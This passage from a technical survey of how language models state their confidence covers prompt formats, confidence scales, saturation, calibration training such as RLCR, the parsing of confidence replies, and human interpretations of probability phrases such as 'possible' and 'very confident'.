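A prompt for several guesses might read, "Give your four best guesses and the probability that each one is correct." For the Interpol question, a model might reply with Lyon at 0.7, Paris at 0.15, Geneva at 0.1 and Brussels at 0.05. The researcher then keeps only the guess with the highest probability.

On SciQ this reduced the ECE from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Going from one guess to four reduced the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056 for GPT-4 and from 0.204 to 0.048 for Claude 2. With one guess, Claude 2 did worse than agreement among its own samples, which had an ECE of 0.181.

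Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after they consider why they might be wrong. A more mechanical explanation is that the probabilities of rival answers should add up to no more than 1, so any probability the model gives to Paris and Geneva is no longer available for Lyon. That would lower the confidence in the top guess even if the model learned nothing from considering the alternatives.

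Their other measurements suggest that lower confidence accounts for most of the benefit. They also calculated ECE after temperature scaling, which fits a single exponent on some questions with known answers and uses it to raise or lower all the confidences together. On SciQ, this reduced the ECE for one, two and four guesses to 0.084, 0.050 and 0.051, so the advantage of four guesses over one shrank from 0.169 to 0.033. Their measure of how well confidence ranks the answers rose only from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four. Extra guesses also raised the ECE where there was little overconfidence to correct. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.024 with one guess and 0.041 with four.

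Asking a model for several guesses is still useful when there are no graded answers for fitting a correction to its stated confidence. It suits questions with short answers but makes little sense for a long report or a piece of code. Yang and colleagues found that asking for four ranked guesses made larger models' confidence more reliable and smaller models' confidence less reliable.

### Reasoning first or not

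A prompt can also ask for reasoning, as in "Explain your thinking step by step, then give your answer and the probability that it is correct." Tian and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer did not noticeably improve gpt-3.5-turbo's calibration. On SciQ, the ECE in the second-turn format was 0.323 with this reasoning and 0.340 without it. Placing the reasoning between the answer and the confidence did not consistently help either.

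Reasoning models write a chain of thought anyway, so the choice of whether to ask for one has largely disappeared. The length of that chain may carry some information about confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B stated lower confidence after longer reasoning. The correlation was −0.41, and −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. Cacioli notes that hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and lower confidence, so the reasoning itself may not lower the confidence.

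### The scale

Most researchers ask for a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 without testing alternatives. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied only the scale in the prompt. A typical prompt of this kind would read, "On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 20 (certain), how sure are you?" Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the grade-school word problems of GSM8K.

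On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42.1% of cases, Llama 4 Maverick wrote 90 in 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4%. The preference for round numbers barely depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 88.1% of the time on MMLU.

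They then made the scale coarser. The table shows the resulting ECE, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0–10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
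| 0–50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0–100 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE for every model. Dai and Wang suggest that models default to round numbers because these are so common in training text, and that a scale ending at 20 has fewer of them. In two open-weight models, multiples of five received over 90% of the probability among the top five candidate tokens on the 0–100 scale, but under 70% on the 0–20 scale.

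The models kept writing numbers near the top of the scale even when the instructions said that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3.1% of the permitted range. Researchers convert a reply to a number between 0 and 1 by its position on the scale, so a model that writes 95 on both scales gets a confidence of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100, but (95 − 60) / 40, or 0.875, on a scale from 60 to 100.

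Scales with unusual limits did not stop models from favoring round numbers either. On a scale from 0 to 73, about one in five of the available numbers is a multiple of five, yet GPT-5.2 gave one in 76.8% of its replies. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies, depending on the model, were clearly outside the permitted range. Designers therefore have little to gain from using an unusual scale.

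Dai and Wang's main evidence for the 0–20 scale is metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to performance on the task. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. They calculated it by counting a confidence as high if it was above 0.9 or 0.95 after conversion to a 0–1 scale. With the 0.9 cutoff, only 10 counts as high on the 0–10 scale, while 19 and 20 both count on the 0–20 scale, so part of the difference between scales could come from the cutoff.

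The paper also contains figures that are hard to reconcile. On MMLU, Gemini gave a confidence of 100 to 66.1% of its answers and was right on 83% of those, barely more than its 82% overall, so about 62% of its wrong answers also received 100. A right answer can at best tie with a wrong answer that received 100, which limits the AUROC to about 0.58. The same calculation gives an average limit of about 0.62 for the three sets of questions, but the paper reports 0.79. The accuracies of 78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini on GSM8K also look low for grade-school problems, and any right answers marked wrong would exaggerate the overconfidence. Other researchers have found the same clustering, so that result is credible, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale needs an independent test.

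### A free number or fixed classes

A prompt can offer a fixed list of answers instead of asking for a number: "Choose one: very low, low, medium, high, very high." The chosen class is easy to extract from the reply, and the order of the classes is known in advance. The main drawback is low resolution, since five classes can't distinguish 92% from 98%. Tian and colleagues also tried a list of likelihood phrases, but then had to assign numbers to them.

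In Cacioli's study, most models answered far fewer questions correctly when they had to choose their confidence from a closed list than when they gave a percentage. Cacioli tested seven instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions, having registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. One prompt asked for an answer followed by a percentage, and the other asked the model to sort its confidence into one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models got 59% to 76% of the questions right with the percentage prompt, but only 0.2% to 4.2% with the ten classes. The abstract says six models, but the table of results shows five. With the ten classes, Llama 3.1 8B still got 65.2% right and the DeepSeek model 25.4%, though only among the minority of their replies that Cacioli could read.

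The probable cause is a flaw in the prompt. As printed, it includes instructions to classify how likely "the answer above" is to be correct and to give no explanation, but no instruction to give an answer in the first place. A model that followed it literally would give only a class, and the grader would mark the reply wrong. Kumaran and colleagues also had a model choose from an ordered list of phrases, but they showed it its own finished answer first, so this wording would have made sense there.

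Cacioli concludes only that most models of this size handle this particular prompt badly and that simpler lists might work. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy losses with phrases, though smaller ones. Anyone who compares numbers with classes should therefore report accuracy under both prompts. If accuracy differs, the two confidence scores refer to different answers and can't be compared directly.

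### How widespread saturation is

The percentage prompt in the same study did not reduce accuracy, but the confidence values it produced were nearly useless. Cacioli had predicted that over 60% of the stated values would be 95 or higher. On average across the seven models, 91.7% of the readable values were that high, with a range from 72.4% to 96.8%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a value below 50. Since the models were wrong on roughly a quarter to two fifths of the questions, they must have stated near-certainty for most of their wrong answers.

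This is an extreme case of saturation, and the setup made it more likely. The prompt had one sentence about confidence, with no examples or explanation of the scale, and Cacioli always took the model's most probable output. The stated confidence still carried some information. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and the seven models' average confidence on a question correlated at 0.50 with its difficulty.

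Larger models' confidence values also cluster near the top of the scale, though less severely for several models. For every model Dai and Wang tested, the most common value was 90, 95 or 100. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, it was right 85% of the time, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100, it was right 79% of the time. These results are only loosely comparable with those for Cacioli's models because the questions and prompts differ. High values are also less of a fault in a more accurate model, since a model that is right 97% of the time should give about 97 most of the time.

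Yang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence mostly did not fall as questions got harder. Average accuracy ranged from 90% on the easiest of their ten question sets to 50% on the hardest, but average confidence stayed high in both small and large models. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, and much less because they stated lower confidence. Wang and colleagues found that more recent models differed widely on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, where average confidence was about 50% for GPT-5-nano and nearly 90% for Gemini 3 Flash.

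Reasoning does not prevent saturation, at least in small models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B each answered a large set of mathematics problems ten times. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered near the top of the scale even when the answer was wrong. There is less evidence on large reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode was also far too confident on Humanity's Last Exam, but its average confidence doesn't show how closely the individual values cluster.

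### Why rescaling cannot restore lost distinctions

If a model's confidence is too high, a function can correct it by replacing each stated value with a more realistic one. Temperature scaling does this, as does a table that replaces "95%" with the share of answers at 95% that were correct. These corrections can lower the overall level of confidence, but they can't separate two answers that received the same value, because both get the same corrected value.

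Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives a confidence of 95% for 90 of them and 60% for the other 10. It gets 66 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 right. The correction replaces each confidence with the share of those answers that were right, so 95% becomes 73.3% and 60% becomes 40%.

| | Confidence for 90 answers | Confidence for 10 answers | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As stated | 95% | 60% | 0.215 | 0.57 |
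| After rescaling | 73.3% | 40% | 0 | 0.57 |

Calibration is now perfect on these questions, but the 24 errors among the 90 answers are as hard to find as before. According to Cacioli, rescaling the confidence scores afterward cannot recover information the model never gave. A user who can tolerate an error rate of 10% still cannot identify a group of answers that meets that limit.

Clustered confidence values are a bigger problem when they are exactly equal. If a model writes 95 for some answers and 99 for others, and is right more often at 99, rescaling can turn this small difference into a larger one, for instance 60% and 85%. If the model writes 95 every time, rescaling cannot separate the answers, and the missing information has to come from somewhere other than that reply. One can ask again with another prompt, average the values from several samples, as Miao and Ungar did with 50 per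 question, or use the probabilities that an open-weight model assigns to the different numbers it could have written.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Prompts can only draw on how a model already expresses confidence in numbers, but training can change how it does this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, each reply receives a score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training does not favor realistic confidence values over unrealistic ones.

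A method called RLCR, which Damani and colleagues developed, therefore subtracts the squared error that the Brier score uses. With *r* again for the mark (1 or 0) and *c* for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = r - (c - r)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. With probability *p* the reward is $1 - (1-c)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $-c^2$. The expected reward is therefore

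$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero when *c* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. At *p* = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for a confidence of 70%, 0.45 for 50% and 0.40 for 100%. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with accuracy, so the model also gains by answering correctly. Without the first *r* in the reward, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

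The square is essential. If the reward were $1 - |c - r|$, its expected value would be $pc + (1-p)(1-c)$. At *p* = 0.7, that is 0.58 for a confidence of 70% and 0.70 for a confidence of 100%. Training would therefore push the model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The derivation shows which value is best, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds it. A model learns only from the values it tries, and a saturated model rarely tries low ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* expresses this with the gradient, the size and direction of the push that training gives to each value:

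$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states value *i*, $\eta_i$ is the internal score that determines this probability, $u_i$ is the expected reward for the value and *J* is the average reward over all values. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, but states its confidence as 95% in 99 of 100 replies and as 40% in the other one, the push towards 40% is about 0.003. If it stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. The push is weaker in the first case only because the model rarely states 40%, so the better value gains probability slowly.

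To get around this, the researchers added a stage of ordinary fine-tuning, which they call CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each question and gave each reply a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the reply was correct, or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies were correct, the correct ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 equaled the success rate of 0.6. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they drew equal numbers of examples for every target value. They trained the model on the reasoning of correct replies only, so that it would not learn to imitate mistakes.

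The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on mathematics problems. The researchers tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly general knowledge and reading.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
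| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error in mathematics without lowering accuracy there. It also raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. These test results suggest that the model learned at least some new distinctions, although the researchers describe AUROC as flat during RLCR training and conclude that the model only shifted probability among a few dominant values. Their criticism is stronger when applied to differences between sets of problems. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a harder set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

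Adding CalibSFT improved every figure in the table and also helped four other reinforcement learning methods. However, the ECE on unfamiliar kinds of questions is still large, at 0.182, and fine-tuning alone made the ranking of answers on those questions worse, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612. The approach also requires access to the model's parameters and questions whose answers a program can check, so developers and users of open-weight models can use it, but not someone who can only send prompts to a commercial system.

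Results from trained models also suggest how fine the scale should be. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.796 when the model chose among "low", "medium" and "high", 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, about 0.86 with probabilities in steps of 0.05, and 0.863 with steps of 0.01. Ranking stopped improving at around 20 levels, which fits Dai and Wang's preference for a 0–20 scale, but ECE continued to fall, from 0.121 with steps of 0.05 to 0.086 with steps of 0.01. With RLCR alone, the three words gave better calibration than probabilities on the non-mathematical questions (ECE of 0.241 compared with 0.328) but worse ranking (AUROC of 0.642 compared with 0.687).

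## How the confidence value is read out of the reply

The model's reply is text, so a program has to convert it to a number before anyone can score it. This step is called parsing, and the parse rate is the share of replies that yield a usable value. The parser's rules matter as much as the prompt, because one reasonable parser can read a reply as 1% while another reads the same reply as 100%.

### A parser, step by step

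Suppose a prompt asks a multiple-choice question with options A to D and ends, "Write your answer, then 'Confidence:' and a whole number from 0 to 100." A parser for the replies could work like this:

1. Remove any reasoning text that comes before the final reply, find "Confidence:" and keep what follows it.
2. Look for a percentage such as "75%". If there is none, look for "X out of N", then for a decimal such as "0.75", and last for a bare whole number.
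3. Convert the match to a scale from 0 to 1. Divide percentages and whole numbers by 100, divide X by N, and leave decimals between 0 and 1 as they are.
4. If the result is below 0 or above 1, either reject it or clip it, which means moving it to the nearest limit.
5. Save the value together with the original reply and a note of which pattern matched, or why none did.

The order in step 2 matters because the longer patterns contain the shorter ones. A program that looked for whole numbers first would find the 8 in "8 out of 10" and return 0.08.

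A strict version of this parser accepts only the format specified in the prompt, a whole number from 0 to 100 with or without a percent sign. A lenient version accepts any of the patterns, ignores the words around them and clips out-of-range values. It also treats a bare number of 1 or less as a value on the 0–1 scale, and searches the whole reply if it can't find "Confidence:". The table shows what each version returns for eight invented replies, all with option C as the model's answer. The first seven rows show only the text after "Confidence:".

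| Reply | Strict parser | Lenient parser | Defensible reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "75%" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "7 or 8 out of 10" | none | 0.80 | 0.75, by a rule fixed in advance |
| "0.9%" | none | 0.009 | none |
| "1" | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 if the model's other replies clearly use the 0–100 scale, otherwise none |
| "95% sure it is not B" | none | 0.95 | none |
| "somewhat confident" | none | none | none, but keep the phrase |
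| "−1" | none | 0.00 | none, recorded as declining to estimate |
| "C. The treaty dates from 1995 and" (the reply ends here) | none | 1.00 | none, recorded as cut off |

The strict parser loses useful information only on "7 or 8 out of 10", which clearly means a value between 0.7 and 0.8. The lenient parser is also slightly off here, because it matches "8 out of 10" and drops the 7.

"0.9%" means less than one chance in a hundred, which is an odd confidence for a model to report in its own choice among four options. The model may have mixed up two scales and meant 90%, but there is no way to tell from the reply. A reply of "1" is more dangerous because both parsers accept it without warning, but one returns 0.01 and the other returns 1. Asking for a percent sign prevents this, since "1%" can't mean certainty.

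"95% sure it is not B" gives the confidence that B is wrong, but the value needed is the confidence that C is right. If A and B were the only options, it would imply 95% for A. With four options, it implies only that the probabilities of A, C and D add up to 95%, so the confidence in C could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. In the last row, the lenient parser finds no confidence field, so it picks up the year 1995, divides it by 100 and clips the result, 19.95, to 1.

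It seems best to start with the strict parser, read a sample of the replies it rejects, and add a written rule for each harmless variation. Doing this before checking which answers were right keeps a researcher from choosing the rules that give a better score.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) used a simpler parser, which took the first whole number in each reply, divided it by 100 and clipped the result. Applied literally, that rule would turn "7 or 8 out of 10" into 0.07 and "0.95" into 0. Such errors matter only if models stray from the requested scale. Counting the replies that contain a decimal point or the words "out of" would show whether they do.

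### How extraction fails

The most familiar failure is that the model replies with a phrase when the prompt asked for a number. Zhang asked six models that answer questions about images to rate their answers from 0 to 100 and "respond with the number only". Depending on the model and question set, 4% to 11% of the replies contained no whole number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident". Zhang dropped these replies from the analysis of verbalized confidence. The eight-token limit on replies may have caused some of the failures, since a model that began "I am somewhat confident in this answer" had no room left for a number.

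The parse rate can be much lower for a single prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave small open-weight models 500 questions from each of five sets, worded each question in five ways, and used a follow-up request to ask for the confidence. With one wording, only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of Mistral-7B's confidence replies on three of the sets contained a readable number. With three other wordings, its parse rate ranged from 29% to 100%. They point out that an average would be a moderate-looking 60% to 70% and hide the very low rates.

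A number in the reply may also be a refusal to estimate confidence. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had 19 language models each label 7,977 items, for instance by emotion or political ideology, and state a confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number for 4,389 items, or 55%. Ibrahim and Zaki interpret these numbers as refusals to estimate. They included the labels for these items when measuring accuracy but left the items out of the calibration results. None of the other 18 models gave a negative value, and none omitted its confidence more than 17 times.

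Clipping would have recorded each of those refusals as certainty that the label was wrong. If half of the labels were right, and no other items fell into the same bin, that bin would add 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.28, to the ECE. A pattern that misses the minus sign could be even worse, because the lenient parser above would then read "−1" as complete certainty that the label was right.

Reasoning models can put the confidence in the wrong part of the output. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models to write their confidence in a separate field, but Qwen3-8B often reached the 64-token limit before it finished reasoning. In 96% of these truncated replies, the parser found no confidence because the field was inside the reasoning text. Searching that text too would be risky, since a model may write a provisional value there or repeat the instruction "from 0 to 100". The truncation also affected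 the answers. Qwen3 seemed to correct 40 wrong answers when a user simply asked again, but Tran later withdrew that result.

Some errors do not change the parse rate. Tran reports that an older results file contained confidences that a program had divided by 100 although they were already between 0 and 1. In that file, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.582 before a user pushed a wrong answer and 0.435 afterwards, while the correct values were 0.497 and 0.375. The wrong figures are almost the same as the model's accuracy, which was 0.59 before and 0.44 after. ECE is always close to accuracy when every confidence is close to zero, so an ECE that nearly equals the accuracy is a reason to check the scale. AUROC does not help detect this error because it depends only on the order of the values.

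Tran also marked Llama-3-8B's confidence values as untrustworthy because they piled up at 0. A pile at either end of the scale can come from the model or from a parser that clips out-of-range values, and finding out which requires reading the original replies.

A confidence value is useless if the parser can't extract the answer it belongs to. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, unreadable answers were more common than unreadable confidence values for most models, with between 9 and 392 unreadable answers per model. One of Zhang's models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repeated a single meaningless token in 333 of its 500 replies on one question set.

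### Asking again

The simplest remedy for an unreadable reply is to repeat the request. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the same prompt will normally produce the same reply, so the second attempt needs either some randomness or a new wording. A new wording can itself change the score. Zhang tried two wordings on one model and question set, and the AUROC differed by up to 0.06.

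If the second request includes the first reply, the model may just translate "somewhat confident" into a number, which may differ from the number it would have given at first. If only the replies that failed to parse get a second request, the hesitant replies come from one prompt and all the others from another. Rerunning every question with the new prompt avoids mixing prompts, but some replies may still fail to parse. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, some parse rates still fell below their minimum of 80%, though not all for the same combinations of model, question set and wording as before.

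Raising the token limit or reducing reasoning can prevent truncated replies. Ibrahim and Zaki at first got many empty replies from Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 because reasoning had used up the tokens. They then switched off Kimi's reasoning and set GLM's to low, after which neither model returned an empty reply. The published confidence scores for these two models were therefore measured with little or no reasoning, and might not hold when the models reason more.

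### Forcing the output format

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. If $\pi(v)$ is the probability that the model would freely write *v*, and each possible reply is a single token, the probability of *v* under the constraint is

$$q(v) = \frac{\pi(v)}{\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{allowed}} \pi(u)}$$

Suppose a model would write "somewhat" with probability 0.90, "70" with 0.06 and "90" with 0.04. If only numbers are allowed, it writes "70" 60% of the time and "90" 40% of the time. The parse rate is 100%, but the values reflect only the tenth of cases in which the model would have written a number anyway. They may suit software that needs a number for every answer, but they can't be used to measure how often a model declines to estimate, because the constraint removes that option.

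Karmakar and Chatterjee compared constrained decoding with a better parser, though for extracting answers rather than confidence. They asked five models to reason step by step about multiple-choice science questions. When the scoring program read only the first character of each reply, average accuracy appeared to be 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for other prompts. Searching the same replies for expressions such as "Final answer: C" gave 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and allowing the model to continue only with a letter from A to D gave 80.8%.

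The two repairs differed most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with text search and 89.6% with constrained decoding. Its replies sometimes became repetitive before they reached the 256-token limit, which caused errors in the text search. Constrained decoding can produce an answer even when the text contains none, so its higher score does not come only from reading the replies more accurately. This is harder to check for confidence values, because no answer key shows whether a forced number matches the one the model would have given with more tokens.

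Ibrahim and Zaki tested a setting that forced structured output. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a handful of answers were still invalid. The parser therefore has to check the range and format of the values even when the interface is supposed to guarantee both.

### A second model as reader

A second language model can read replies that fixed patterns cannot parse. If the reply contains "three chances in four", the second model only has to transcribe it as 0.75, and the value still comes from the first model. A person can check a sample of such transcriptions. If the reply contains "somewhat confident", the second model has to supply the number itself, so it is acting as a judge model and its output is a phrase mapping.

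A judge model's score may also reflect things other than confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 80 models and used Llama 4 Maverick to score how much uncertainty the wording of each reply conveyed. Small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of how sure they were. The judge tended to score such replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models got a good AUROC. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the link between ignoring instructions and making mistakes, not to better uncertainty estimates. Letting the judge return "no confidence stated" would separate these replies from ones that express high uncertainty.

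Filling in a default value can have the same effect without a second model. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assigned a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever a reply omitted the value or did not follow the template. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 90 of its answers, and 72 of those 90 are right. It gives no readable confidence for the other ten, two of which are right. The 90 readable values are all the same, so their AUROC is 0.5. Filling in 50% for the other ten raises the AUROC to 0.64, although the model never stated two different levels of confidence.

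### Accepting phrases

The remaining option is to keep the reply in the analysis by assigning the phrase a number, such as 0.6 for "somewhat confident". If all the numerical replies are 90% or higher, assigning 0.3 instead of 0.6 does not change AUROC, but it can change ECE and the Brier score a good deal. Storing the original phrase beside the assigned number lets other researchers repeat the calculation with a different value or exclude the phrases.

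## Why "very confident" has no single numerical value

Researchers who use a fixed table to convert phrases into numbers, recording "somewhat confident" as 0.6 for example, assume that each phrase stands for one number that is the same for every speaker, reader and occasion. Ulmer and colleagues note that language model researchers either choose the numbers themselves or take them from studies in which people translated phrases into probabilities. Those studies give usable averages, but they also contain evidence against every part of that assumption.

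### Disagreement between people

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

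David Wark followed this up in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964) with a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. For each of 41 expressions, they picked a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or rejected the question. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one. Only 16 of the 41 passed. The table shows examples that passed and failed.

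| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, officials | Analysts within 10 points | Officials within 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% | 81% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Believe | 70 | 70 | 55% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |

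Wark's test is lenient, since two people can both be within 10 points of the most common answer and still be 20 points apart. Even so, "believe" failed it, which suggests that a model's "I believe it is Lyon" would be hard to turn into a number. Wark also found that the officials, who read intelligence reports, consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts, who wrote them. The survey was informal, and Wark admits that people in the same office may have compared answers.

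Later research found similar disagreement. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), participants translated five phrases into numbers, with standard deviations between 11 and 17 percentage points. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Adam Kucharski describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave numbers for 19 phrases. "Realistic possibility" varied the most. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but there is no obvious reason why this would create disagreement.

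"Possible" is the hardest word to turn into a number. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compared 20 studies and singled it out as meaning distinctly different things to different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes the answers as having two peaks, one near zero and one near 50%. Kent had already identified two uses that may explain this. Some people use "possible" for anything that is neither certain nor impossible, without suggesting any odds, while others use it for low odds, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%.

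An average is misleading when the answers have two peaks, as they do for "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* gives a human average of about 37% for the word, and Ulmer and colleagues give 42%. Both values are between the peaks, so a table that uses either one gives "possible" a probability that relatively few people have in mind. Even an individual answer of 50% can be misleading, because when a respondent in Wark's survey marked several adjacent values, Wark recorded their average. Someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%.

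### A range of numbers for one person

Even one person does not use a phrase precisely enough to give it a fixed number, so a researcher could not solve the problem by making a separate table for each speaker. *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore describes a phrase by how well it fits every probability from 0 to 1. A fit of 0 means that the phrase does not describe that probability at all, and a fit of 1 means that it describes it perfectly. The resulting curve is called a membership function.

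To measure how well a phrase fits each probability, researchers showed a participant two spinners, wheels of chance with sectors of different sizes, and asked which spinner's probability the phrase described better and by how much. They calculated the degree of fit at each probability from many such comparisons. Degrees of fit are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, because a phrase can fit both 0.7 and 0.8 perfectly.

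Suppose that one reader's degrees of fit for "very confident" are as follows, with zero everywhere else:

| Probability | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree of fit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

There are at least two reasonable ways to reduce this to one number. One is to take the probability with the best fit, which is 1.0. The other is to average the probabilities, weighting each one by its degree of fit $\mu(p)$:

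$$W = \frac{\sum_p p\,\mu(p)}{\sum_p \mu(p)} = \frac{0.14 + 0.40 + 0.72 + 1.00}{2.5} \approx 0.90$$

So "very confident" would become either 100% or 90% for the same reader on the same occasion. Using a range still requires choosing a cutoff. The range is 80% to 100% if the fit must be at least 0.5, but 70% to 100% if any fit above zero counts.

Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that these curves are stable over time and helped predict which of two lotteries people would choose when a phrase described the chance of winning. Most curves had a single peak, but a sizeable minority rose steadily towards 1 or fell steadily from 0. The two methods can differ most for that minority.

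People in the 1986 experiment also directly stated the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could mean. The typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". In another experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65 people gave ranges for 19 terms, and the typical range was zero only for "absolutely impossible", "tossup" and "absolutely certain".

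People are also inconsistent when they choose their own phrases. In a 1988 experiment, 20 people described 11 spinner probabilities in their own words and used 111 different phrases between them. For about half of the phrases, the probabilities they described varied more within one person's use than between people. So even a separate table for each speaker, converting phrases to probabilities, would leave much of the uncertainty.

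Ulmer and colleagues mention that in some theories of meaning, a phrase such as "likely" is true whenever the probability is above some threshold, so it gives a minimum rather than a range around a central value. If the threshold is 60%, "It is likely that Interpol is in Lyon" is true even when the speaker is 99% sure, and converting "likely" to 70% would understate the speaker's confidence by 29 percentage points.

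Numbers are somewhat vague too. Wallsten and Budescu cite experiments in which people's understanding of numerical probabilities was imprecise and changed with context. People also round their numbers. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five, so an "85%" from a person often means roughly 85%. But in the spinner experiment, people on average applied a given number to a narrower set of probabilities than they did a given phrase.

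### Events, consequences and the other phrases on offer

Even a single reader can assign the same phrase different numbers, depending on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues describe 1986 research by Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox in which people assigned a phrase a higher probability when it referred to a common event than to a rare one. For example, "a good chance of rain" would suggest a higher number in a rainy month than in a dry one.

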